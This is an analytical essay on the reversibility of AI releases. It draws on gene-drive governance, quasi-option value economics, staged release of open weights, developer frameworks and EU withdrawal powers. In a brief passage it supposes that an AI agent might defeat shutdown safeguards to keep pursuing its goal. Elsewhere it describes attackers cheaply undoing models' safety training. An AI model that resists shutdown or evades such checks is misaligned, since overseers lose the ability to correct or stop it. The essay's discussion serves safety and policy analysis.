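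Target Malaria's account mentions no harm from the mosquitoes. A Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release, and the project's legal permits did not protect it when the government changed its position. Developers should therefore plan for a withdrawal order unrelated to any technical fault, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

The government could close the laboratories in a day, but about 16,000 mosquitoes had already been outdoors for a week. Because they carried no gene drive, the modification was likely to fade without further releases. If the team had released a self-sustaining drive, it would have kept spreading after the project ended, when the people best able to track it were gone. Neighbouring countries would still have been affected by a decision that Burkina Faso had already reversed.

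Campaigners have asked for an international moratorium on gene drives for years, partly for this reason. Members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity rejected a ban in November 2018 and agreed that governments should assess each project separately, with input from local communities. Grens reported in *The Scientist* that some people read the agreement as permission to go ahead and others as a serious restriction. In 2024 the members adopted voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives, according to the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024). The United States, where much of the research takes place, has never joined the convention.

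In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups, voted down a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species and adopted a policy on synthetic biology (EnviroNews Nigeria, *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*). Even the Outreach Network, which supports the research, says the policy is not a blanket endorsement.

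In 2026, delegates to the UN talks had still not agreed on many passages of a draft decision on synthetic biology. One of these concerned whether an expert group should meet in person, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD)'s text. Third World Network, which is critical of the technology, said that delegates had left the major differences to the October conference in Armenia. That conference ended on 31 October with decisions on both synthetic biology and the risk assessment of modified organisms, according to the CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

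Research has continued elsewhere in Africa. Tanzanian scientists have built a gene-drive mosquito, and Dickson Lwetoijera of the Ifakara Health Institute told a conference in June 2026 that the aim was to stop mosquitoes from carrying or transmitting malaria parasites (allAfrica, *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria*, 2026). The company Oxitec began releasing self-limiting mosquitoes in Djibouti in 2024, and LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announces research there that should inform larger trials. No team is known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild.

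Supporters of the research point out that malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and that a moratorium would delay the evidence needed to judge the technology. This is a strong argument for cage experiments and self-limiting releases, but a weaker one for an open release of a self-sustaining drive, because the experiment that provides the evidence might itself be a permanent release.

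### What AI developers can borrow

The most useful practice to copy is classifying a release, before anyone makes it, by how it would persist. A regulator does not need to know exactly what a modified mosquito will do to ask whether its genes will die out. Someone assessing an AI agent can likewise ask whether it can copy itself or start other agents, and what it needs from its operator to keep running. If the answers are unclear, the agent should stay in a closed test environment, much as an insect whose gene drive has an unknown threshold should stay in its cage.

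AI developers can also build systems that stop on their own. Suppose an agent needs a credential that expires every 30 days unless its operator renews it. If the operator loses track of some copies and stops all renewals, every copy stops within 30 days. If expiry dates are spread evenly, the average copy runs for another 15 days, which is level 2 on the recallability scale even if nobody has found any of the lost copies. As with the revocable credentials described earlier, this works only if the agent can't do its job without the credential.

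Developers should be equally strict about antidotes. A plan to release a second AI program to find and stop the first has the weaknesses of a reversal drive, and counter-worms such as Welchia have already gone badly wrong. An assessor should score the deployment as if the antidote didn't exist until someone has tested it against copies that are spreading under realistic conditions. A test with a few cooperative copies on one network corresponds to a cage experiment, which justifies more research but is weak grounds for approving a release.

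Gene drives spread far more slowly than computer worms, which limits the comparison. The drive in the first table needs about a generation to double, or several weeks for mosquitoes, so a committee could meet between doublings. The experimental AI worm doubled in under two days on average, and Slammer in seconds. A review process that gives experts a year to study each stage of a mosquito trial would be far too slow for an escaped worm.

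Mosquitoes also don't try to defeat the barriers around them. They evolve resistance when random changes happen to survive, whereas an attacker can study a safeguard and remove it. An AI agent might do the same if a shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal. A built-in expiry date therefore protects much better against loss and neglect than against someone who wants the system to keep running.

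Gene drives and model weights differ most in how easily they can be copied. Moving a gene drive to another continent requires transporting live animals or rebuilding the drive in a laboratory, and the animals then have to find mates of the right species. Anyone with an internet connection can copy published weights. Releasing enough ordinary mosquitoes can also dilute a threshold-dependent drive until it disappears, but publishing safe models doesn't remove existing copies of a dangerous one.

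## How much irreversibility should count in a release decision

Publishing a model's weights can be the right decision even though nobody can take them back. People are often right to do things they can't undo, such as getting vaccinated or having children. So an assessor who has placed a release at level 4 still has to decide how much that should count against it. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s, mostly for forests and rivers.

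### Quasi-option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it is in its natural state. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Both found that keeping the land wild is worth more than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison suggests, because the owner can decide again after learning more. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value quasi-option value.

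The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The owner knows what crops would earn but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic material. If the owner waits to find out, clearing the forest then yields 140 in total, whereas keeping it yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it proves ordinary. Waiting therefore lets the owner choose the better course in either case, a choice that clearing the forest at the start would have removed.

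Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn something before choosing again. It matters even to someone who is indifferent to risk, because being able to act on new information raises the average result. If waiting would reveal nothing, quasi-option value is zero, even when the choice is permanent.

Hanemann points out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. This is often untrue for AI, because some faults appear only when many people use a model.

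### Hosting a model before publishing it

An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to AI. A developer is planning how to release a new model over two years. Hosting the model brings society €6 million of benefits a year, and publishing its weights brings €10 million a year because more people can use and adapt it. The model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case it causes €60 million of harm in each year it is available, whether hosted or published. The developer can withdraw a hosted model completely but can't withdraw published weights. A year of hosting always reveals the danger if there is one.

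| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the weights now | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 |
| Host first, then open regardless | 6 − 6 = 0 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 |
| Host first, then open only if no danger is found | 6 − 6 = 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |

The 6 subtracted in each case is the expected harm, 10 per cent of 60. The last plan has no expected harm to subtract in the second period, because the developer publishes the model only if it is safe and withdraws it if it is dangerous.

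A developer who compared only the first two plans would publish at once. Learning adds 5 to the value of hosting first, which makes it the better plan. In the one case in ten in which the model is dangerous, the developer avoids a second period with 10 of benefit and 60 of harm. That avoids a net harm of 50, or 5 when averaged over all ten cases.

The OECD chapter defines quasi-option value more narrowly, as the gain over the best plan that involves no waiting. That plan is worth 8 here, so the gain is 1. Both figures are correct, but anyone who quotes the 5 should add that waiting leaves the developer only 1 better off than publishing immediately.

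The result also depends on q, the probability that the model is dangerous. Opening now is worth 20 − 120q and hosting first is worth 16 − 70q, so hosting first is better whenever q is above 8 per cent. An ordinary cost-benefit test would approve opening now until q reached about 17 per cent, where expected harm cancels the benefits. Between 8 and 17 per cent, opening now would therefore pass the test even though hosting first is the better choice. Above about 23 per cent, even hosting first does more harm than good on average.

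In this example, hosting earns nothing on average in the first period, so its only value is what the developer learns. If closed tests could reveal the same danger, the developer could test in the first period, publish a safe model in the second, and also reach a total of 9 without exposing anyone to harm.

### When hosting first stops being better

The example assumes that a year of hosting always reveals the danger. If the probability is instead d, hosting first is worth 4 + 5d, which beats opening now only if d is above 80 per cent, a demanding threshold. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within two days because ordinary users encountered it, but a skill that only a trained virologist would think to ask for could go unnoticed for a year. Hosting also reveals only how the model behaves with its filters in place, so a developer who intends to publish the model has to test a version without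 safeguards too, or it may learn little about the danger of publishing it.

Residue also weakens the case. If withdrawal stops only a share s of the later harm, hosting first is worth 3 + 6s, and the case holds only if s exceeds five sixths. A developer could switch off every server and still fall short of that share if competitors had already distilled the dangerous ability or someone had stolen the weights.

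The third weak point is harm that would happen anyway, for instance because criminals already have a similar model. If a share m of the harm would happen anyway, opening now is worth 8 + 12m and hosting first is worth 9 + 6m, so hosting first is better only if m is less than one sixth.

Each of these calculations changes one assumption and supposes that everything else works perfectly, but real deployments fall short in several ways at once. Suppose detection works 90 per cent of the time and withdrawal stops 90 per cent of the later harm. Each figure is well above its own threshold, but together they reduce the value of hosting first to 7.96, slightly less than the value of opening now.

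The thresholds are strict because hosting first starts with a lead of only 1. If a dangerous model caused 120 units of harm per period instead of 60, hosting first would beat immediate publication whenever detection worked more than 36 per cent of the time. Below about 73 per cent, though, it would be better not to release the model at all.

### What is lost by waiting

The most obvious objection is that delay is irreversible too, since a clinic that could have used an open model this year can't later recover the benefit it missed. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility that have opposite implications for when to act. Environmental damage may be permanent, which is a reason to act early. But a policy to prevent it may have unrecoverable costs, such as equipment that power stations must install, which is a reason to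 wait before adopting the policy.

In Pindyck's simplest model, a government can permanently end emissions of a pollutant at a cost it can never recover. An ordinary cost-benefit test would approve this once the harm from each unit of pollution reached a certain level. Pindyck finds that the government should wait until the harm reaches γ/(γ − 1) times that level, where γ is above 1 and falls as the future becomes more uncertain. The government waits for one and a half times that level if γ is 3, and twice that level if γ is 2. When environmental damage is also irreversible, uncertainty can favour either acting sooner or waiting. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the economic irreversibility is often the larger of the two.

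In the AI example, hosting first gives up 4 of benefit in the first year, and the totals already include this loss. A slightly larger benefit from open weights would reverse the ranking. If they brought benefits of 11 a period instead of 10, opening now would be worth 10 and hosting first 9.9. An assessor who studies the dangers for months but guesses at the benefits could easily get the ranking wrong.

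Still, the developer can end a delay whenever it stops seeming worthwhile, so the loss from delay grows only as long as somebody chooses to continue, whereas harm from a published model can continue after everyone involved wants it to stop. This difference is smaller if a temporary restriction is likely to become permanent, or if companies abandon the work in the meantime. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites evidence that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability.

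A more philosophical objection is that everything is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that someone who plays tennis instead of working has lost that afternoon forever. If every act is irreversible, irreversibility can't help anyone choose between acts. Sunstein responds by separating two meanings of the word. The first is option value, the idea that it can be worth giving something up to stay flexible while information is missing. The second covers losses that differ in kind from what people might gain in exchange, such as the extinction of a species.

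Under the first meaning, the practical test for a release decision is whether the developer could learn something that would make it want to reverse the release, but be unable to. This is rarely a problem with a tennis match. The second meaning matters when a model might help someone kill large numbers of people. Most of us wouldn't accept that making a million offices slightly more productive makes up for those deaths, and quasi-option value can't settle the question because calculating it requires putting gains and losses on one scale.

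Few studies have measured quasi-option value. The OECD chapter describes research on forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for another year before committing was worth over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement. These results differ too much from each other, and concern decisions too unlike AI releases, to supply a standard figure. But they suggest estimating the direct benefits and harms first, since an error there can easily outweigh any adjustment for irreversibility.

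### Marginal risk and models already available

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the danger of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models and older technology such as web search. If a criminal can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model protects nobody. They reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that most studies had not clearly measured the added risk.

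That finding dates from February 2024, when models were much weaker, and it was about the quality of the evidence. A study that fails to measure the added risk doesn't show that the risk is small. But the principle is sound, which is why the example includes the share m. Anthropic used similar reasoning in June 2026 when it objected that less capable models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5.

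The same argument applies to benefits. If existing models would cause half the harm anyway, they may also provide half the benefits. In the example, both totals then fall by half, to 4 and 4.5, and hosting first is still the better option. The limit of one sixth applies only when existing models duplicate the harm but not the benefits. That is possible, since a fraudster may be satisfied with last year's model while a hospital needs the new one, but the claim needs evidence.

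The comparison should also account for whether anyone can withdraw the existing model. If the only equivalent is hosted, its developer could still block the dangerous use later. Publishing the weights of a second model with the same abilities would make that use impossible to block, so the second model's marginal risk includes this loss of control.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose ten developers publish models in turn, and each model raises the existing risk of misuse by 10 per cent. Each developer can call its own increase modest, but after the tenth release the risk is about 2.6 times the original level. A regulator should therefore measure the added risk against a fixed starting date as well as against the latest model.

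Equivalents that don't exist yet are harder to account for. If a rival will certainly publish one at the start of the second period, the developer's choice affects only the first period, in which opening earns 4 and hosting earns 0, so publishing at once is better. But the rival may be making the same calculation about the developer. If each publishes because it expects the other to, both cause harm that they would have avoided by agreeing to wait.

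### When many developers can release

Developers may also release too much even when they all want what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take an action that affects all the others. If each member acts on their own judgement, the action happens more often than it should, because only one of them needs to overestimate its benefits.

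Suppose publishing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, and each developer able to publish one has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If the errors are independent, the chance that somebody publishes is 40 per cent with ten developers and 64 per cent with twenty. In practice developers read the same research and share some mistakes, so the figures would differ, but adding another developer never lowers the chance that somebody publishes.

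Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgement suggests. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disagrees and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their advice. This is a serious weakness, since much progress has come from people who went ahead when others thought they were wrong.

The argument for holding back is much stronger for publishing a model than for hosting it, because a hosted model can be withdrawn. If an overconfident developer hosts a model and turns out to be right about it, other people benefit from the developer's boldness. If the developer is wrong, withdrawing the model can limit the damage.

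The same arithmetic works against vetoes, which let the most pessimistic judgement decide instead of the most optimistic. If any one of ten bodies could block a release, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly opposing a good one, a good release would be blocked about 40 per cent of the time.

### What economic models of AI adoption conclude

In the example a single developer has two periods to plan for. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a whole economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to go back. A planner acting for society should let a sector switch when

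this year's gain > μ × λ × η × L.

Here μ is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, and L is the total loss from being stuck with the harmful technology. If every sector could always switch back, η and the right-hand side would both be zero, and the planner would adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

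In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of disaster at 20 per cent, its expected arrival at 20 years and η at one half. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the estimate falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up, and the last sectors should switch after about 40 years. Setting η to one tenth in the same formula shortens this to about 22 years. If their assumptions are roughly right, making it easier to switch back would let society fully adopt the new technology about 18 years earlier.

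They also find that a technology that grows faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year instead of 2.6, full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of 40, because in their model the damage from misuse grows with the technology's abilities. This holds only if the harm from a disaster exceeds the technology's benefits. In sectors where the harm is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

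ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, which makes such long delays look unrealistic for AI. That pace is still consistent with the planner's answer being right. Acemoglu and Lensman expect private companies to adopt too quickly, because the companies bear only part of any damage.

A more serious problem is that their model assumes society finds out about a disaster at the same rate whether everybody uses the technology or nobody does. Arrow and Fisher made a similar assumption about wild land. Gans assumes instead that harms may appear only through use, so wider adoption reveals them sooner. The table gives Gans's results for the first period, compared with a world where nobody can learn anything.

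| How people discover the harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through real use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| Through tests outside the market | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

An optimist here is a planner who would adopt the technology on present evidence, and a pessimist is one who wouldn't. With real use and reversible adoption, even a moderately pessimistic planner should adopt fully in order to learn. If b is the benefit per period, h the harm and v the weight given to the second period, the planner should adopt when the chance of harm is below

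(1 + v) × b ÷ (h + v × b).

(The denominator in Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign, but the payoffs in the same draft give a plus.) With the earlier hosting figures (a benefit of 6 and a harm of 60) and equal weight on both periods, the limit is about 18 per cent. Without learning, it would be 10 per cent.

Gans's result supports hosting a model early more than it supports publishing the weights. However, developers with a good off-switch can become careless, as the comparison with bombers suggested, and in the two-period example this could easily cancel the advantage of hosting. Suppose one developer plans to publish the weights and tests thoroughly, which keeps the chance of danger at 10 per cent, while another plans to host the model and skips some tests. If skipping them raises the chance above 11.4 per cent, hosting first is worth less than the 8 from careful publication.

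We lack direct evidence of how much this happens in AI. Gans's planner is rational and takes the extra risk deliberately, not carelessly. The remedy is probably to require the same tests before any release, whether or not it can be withdrawn, and to treat the off-switch as protection against whatever the tests miss.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) also model disagreement between developers, who are more optimistic, and the rest of society. In their model, a regulator can't observe exactly what developers believe. A developer can try an AI system on a limited number of users, which may reveal its harms, and then either release it to everyone or withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues find that when uncertainty is high, the regulator does best to require such a trial, set its size, and use the results to approve or forbid wider release. They see Anthropic's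 restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary trial of this kind.

Some analyses treat irreversible release as a special case in which the regulator decides once, based on expected benefits and harms, without trials. This doesn't fit open weights well, because a developer can almost always run a small hosted trial and withdraw it before publishing the weights, which can't be withdrawn. Such a trial is most valuable when the release that follows is irreversible.

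A trial helps only if somebody will act on the result. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding whether to adopt AI. Unlike waiting, a pilot in this model costs money but teaches a company something about its own work. The paper also notes that a series of decisions is a real option only if there is a meaningful choice at the end. A developer that announces a publication date before its hosted trial begins has in effect chosen the second plan in the first table, which was worth only 4.

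### Penalties, thresholds and stronger evidence

An assessor can allow for irreversibility by subtracting a penalty from the value of an irreversible release. Acemoglu and Lensman derive a similar penalty, a tax on using the new technology before a disaster. The tax is higher in sectors that are less likely to be able to switch back, and it falls as people become more confident that no disaster is coming, provided they learn faster than the technology improves.

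The penalty has to vary with the value of what the developer could learn. In the two-period example, a penalty of 5 on immediate publication gives the right answer when the chance of danger is 10 per cent. At 2 per cent, learning is worth only 1, opening now is worth 17.6, and hosting first, with learning, is worth 14.6. The same penalty would reduce the value of opening to 12.6 and wrongly favour hosting. A penalty can also count the same thing twice. The OECD chapter stresses that quasi-option value is not a separate component of what a forest is worth, so an assessor who has already included the later decision in the calculation shouldn't subtract anything more.

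Penalties for actual harm also have the weakness that they depend on the developer's own estimate of the risk. If the developer in the example had to pay for all the damage but was convinced that the chance of danger was 2 per cent, it would expect to do better by publishing at once, even if everyone else put the chance at 10 per cent. Guerreiro and colleagues find that liability fails for this reason, and works even less well if the harm could exceed what the company can pay.

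A regulator can set a threshold without guessing what developers believe. It could forbid developers to publish any model with a more than 8 per cent chance of being dangerous, or any model with a particular ability. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a version in which low-risk sectors may use the technology freely while high-risk ones must wait until a set date. Thresholds also suit harms that money can't make up for, because nobody has to put a price on those harms.

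However, the right threshold depends on the size of the harm. If the model in the example could cause harm of 120 per period instead of 60, hosting first would become the better choice at a chance of 3.6 per cent instead of 8. A fixed threshold also gives a developer whose estimate is 8.1 per cent a strong incentive to look for reasons to lower it to 7.9.

The third method is to demand stronger evidence before a release that nobody can withdraw. For a hosted model, a regulator might accept 299 independent tests without a dangerous result, which would show with 95 per cent confidence that the danger appears in fewer than 1 in 100 such tests. For open weights, it might require the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which takes 2,995 clean tests. This makes the developer learn more about the danger before the release, whereas a penalty can be applied without anyone learning more.

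More tests help only if they resemble what people will do with the model. Asking it three thousand harmless questions reveals little about how it will behave after someone removes its safeguards. No number of tests brings the risk to zero, so a regulator can always demand more, and one who keeps doing so effectively bans the model without having to defend a ban.

For most open releases, requiring stronger evidence is probably the best of the three approaches, with a threshold for abilities that could cause mass deaths. Penalties are more useful for comparing several moderate risks, where setting the penalty wrong does limited damage. Whoever demands the evidence should say beforehand which tests would be enough and when the decision will follow, so that the developer knows what it has to show and everyone else knows how long the wait will be.

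## Making the release decision and keeping the power to withdraw

A developer can apply this reasoning in six steps. It lists the possible forms of release, scores how far it could withdraw each one, and states the worst credible harm. It then sets the evidence each form requires, chooses the most open form the evidence supports, and writes down what would make it widen or withdraw the release. The order matters because a developer that picks the form first is likely to look for evidence that justifies it.

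### Listing and scoring the forms of release

Suppose a company has trained Lathe, a model that writes and repairs software. (Lathe and all its figures are invented.) The full version needs specialised chips, and a small version runs on a laptop. The company could host the full version, publish its weights, or offer them as a gated download, only to organisations that the company has checked and that have signed a contract. It could also build the small version into a code editor and update it remotely.

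The exposure formula and the five-level scale from earlier give these scores.

| Form | r | T₁ (days) | Exposure (days) | Level for an ordinary fault | Level for deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | 0.01 | 0.1 | about 4 | 1 | 1 |
| On-device version | 0.05 | 14 | about 32 | 2 | 4 |
| Gated download | 0.15 | 20 | about 72 | 3 | 3, or 4 after a leak |
| Public weights | 0.9 | 30 | about 332 | 4 | 4 |

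The on-device version has two very different scores. Most users will let the editor update itself, so the company can replace a faulty model within weeks. But anyone who wants to misuse the model can copy its file out of the editor and keep it.

A gated download depends on every holder keeping the file safe. If each holder independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with 20 holders and 63 per cent with 200. Meta's LLaMA leaked within weeks of its gated release, so a gated download with many approved holders should count as level 4.

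### The worst credible harm

A harm is credible if someone can describe the steps that lead to it and tests show that the model can do the difficult ones. Lathe's worst ordinary fault would be writing the same security flaw into thousands of programs, and its worst misuse would be criminals using it to break into hospital systems.

The company has to judge the risk of misuse by what an attacker could turn the model into, not by how the finished product behaves. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups who might misuse an open model: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the developer's own. Because one group can pass a version without safeguards to the others, the company has to test public weights against what the most capable group could do, even if it worries mainly about amateurs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*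 cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

The company retrains Lathe on examples of attacks and tests it on 100 known software flaws. The full version writes a working attack for 44 of them. The best open model already available, retrained in the same way, does so for 18, so publishing the full version would add a lot to what criminals can do. The small version should be compared with open models that run on a laptop, because some attackers have no access to larger machines. It writes a working attack for 6 of the flaws, and the best of those models does so for 9.

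Such comparisons go out of date quickly. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities (reported in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If that gap holds, another developer may publish a model as capable as Lathe within a year.

### Evidence for each form

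The less a developer can do after release, the more it needs to know beforehand.

| Form | Evidence required before release | Result for Lathe |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Attempts to get past the safeguards rarely succeed, and someone has timed the off-switch | No successes in 299 attempts; switch not yet timed |
| On-device version | The small version adds little to misuse even after retraining, and a device can recover from a bad update | Passes |
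| Gated download | Each holder can protect the file, and has agreed to delete it on request | Passes for 20 holders, fails for 200 |
| Public weights | Outside experts with full access find little added danger after retraining | Fails, with 44 attacks against 18 |

As worked out earlier, 299 attempts with no successes give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 succeed. If the company had decided in advance to tolerate one success, it would have needed 473 attempts. It must not change the rule after seeing a success, because almost any model will pass if the testers can keep testing until the results look good.

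Safeguards count as evidence that a hosted service is safe, but they count for very little once a model's weights are public. Tse and colleagues report that attackers have defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. They recommend giving auditors of open models full access to the weights. They cite OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, which compared a retrained version of the model with other open and closed models on biological and cyber misuse.

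A developer should also repeat the tests after a material change. Tse and colleagues give as examples new training data, new training methods, a different architecture, added tools or agent abilities, and a different form of release. If the company later lets Lathe browse the web, the 299 clean attempts will be weak evidence about the changed system.

### Choosing a form and setting conditions

A developer should choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports, because openness has real benefits and there should be a reason for withholding them. It can choose different forms for different users. The company hosts the full version for the public once it has timed how long it takes to switch the model off. It gives the weights to 20 teams that defend hospital software on networks with no outside connection. Sharing the weights carries a 10 per cent chance of a leak each year,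 so it makes sense only if the teams can't do the work through the hosted service.

The small version goes into the code editor, where anyone determined can extract the file. The company might as well consider publishing it openly, which would let researchers study it at little added risk.

The company then writes down its conditions for changing the decision while it has no launch date to meet. It will reconsider publishing the full weights when the best public model comes within five points of Lathe on the attack test and the 20 teams have repaired the worst flaws they found. To stop developers from raising the public level five points at a time, it also compares Lathe with the models available on a fixed date.

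Each condition for withdrawal includes a trigger and an action. If a new way past the safeguards works in more than 1 in 100 attempts, the company turns off security work for everyone except approved defenders. If an attack traced to Lathe is under way, the person on duty stops the affected function immediately and reviews the evidence afterwards. If the weights leak, the company warns hosting sites, cloud companies and the makers of vulnerable software.

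### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and checks the results of each step before taking the next. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model this way in 2019, publishing the smallest version first and the largest nine months later. OpenAI could not withdraw a version once it was published, but the early versions were weaker.

It is better to release a dangerous model first in stages that the developer can reverse. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened hosted access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework that presents this release as a good example. The stages gave defenders time to prepare, but Anthropic's later tests showed that they did not make the published weights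 hard to misuse.

A stage can reveal only problems common enough to appear in it. Suppose Lathe's 20 partners each have 50 people using it for 30 days, or 30,000 user-days in all. The trial has a 95 per cent chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 10,000 user-days, but only a 3 per cent chance of revealing one that appears once in a million. A developer should therefore decide how rare a fault it needs to catch and set the size of the trial accordingly.

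Somebody also has to choose the early users. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations approved by the White House. The list is not public and nobody can apply to join it. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. A small first stage is sensible, but if the selection is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the chosen organisations were the best able to find faults.

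### What existing frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a criterion close to recallability. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI decides which abilities to track by asking whether the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion applies to the harm rather than the release, so a pandemic would be irremediable whether the model behind it was hosted or published. Thezvi objects that the framework covers only specific, named threats. A harm that builds up slowly might never meet the criterion, even if published weights kept it going for years.

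If a model reaches the framework's High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. These rules are from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

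*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. Both companies keep the weights of their leading models private, so the security controls serve mainly to prevent theft. Google DeepMind also publishes smaller models called Gemma, as the invented company might do with the small version of Lathe.

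Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 dealt with release more directly. Under it, Meta would keep a model inside the company if the model significantly helped someone cause a listed catastrophe, and would stop development if the catastrophe could not happen without the model. Tse and colleagues cite a later Meta framework as an example of a developer admitting that methods for monitoring open models after release are underdeveloped.

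Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A green model's risk stays acceptable even after people modify it, so the developer can publish the weights. A yellow model needs a restricted channel, such as access for vetted researchers, approved downloads or hosting. The developer does not release a red model. If a published model turns out to be red, the only measures left in the framework are those that others, such as hosting sites, can take. Lathe's small version would probably be green and its full version yellow.

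*MAIAM* would be stricter, placing a model in the highest tier indicated by any of its ability, independence, field of use or intended purpose. A coding agent that works for long periods with authority to act on outside systems would move towards the top tier, where nobody may publish the weights. That ban would apply even if criminals could already download an equally capable model, in which case it would protect very little. But *MAIAM* addresses a weakness in the company frameworks well by having independent bodies certify the tiers instead of developers.

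### Who can order a withdrawal

A developer can drop the conditions it sets for itself whenever it wants. A government can order a withdrawal against the developer's wishes, but the order works only to the extent that the developer controls the copies.

Article 20 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. The provider must also inform distributors and users. These duties apply to the listed high-risk uses from December 2027. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds that a risky system breaks the rules can order the same measures, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the provider doesn't comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.

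Fifteen working days is reasonable for a product that people must return, but very slow for a hosted model. If the provider used the whole period, the model would run for about 21 more days, which is level 2 exposure for a system it could have stopped in an afternoon. Authorities should set a much shorter deadline for hosted models.

Lathe on its own would be a general-purpose model, so the relevant power is in Article 93, which lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, backed by fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could use this power from August 2026. The article refers to recalling a "model", but the Act defines recall only for systems, so it isn't clear what a provider would have to do about files that people have already downloaded.

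The Commission's powers may also cover some altered versions. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider under EU law if the changes significantly affect its generality, abilities or systemic risk. This helps when a company sells a modified model under its own name, but not when someone uploads one anonymously.

The US export order against Anthropic in June 2026 worked on the day it arrived, but its legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to foreigners, but a user who sends a question to a hosted model never sees its weights. The department had stated in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The department could reply that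 users can distil a model's abilities from its answers, but the rules don't treat software as released just because someone could laboriously reconstruct its source code. A company sued over the order on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

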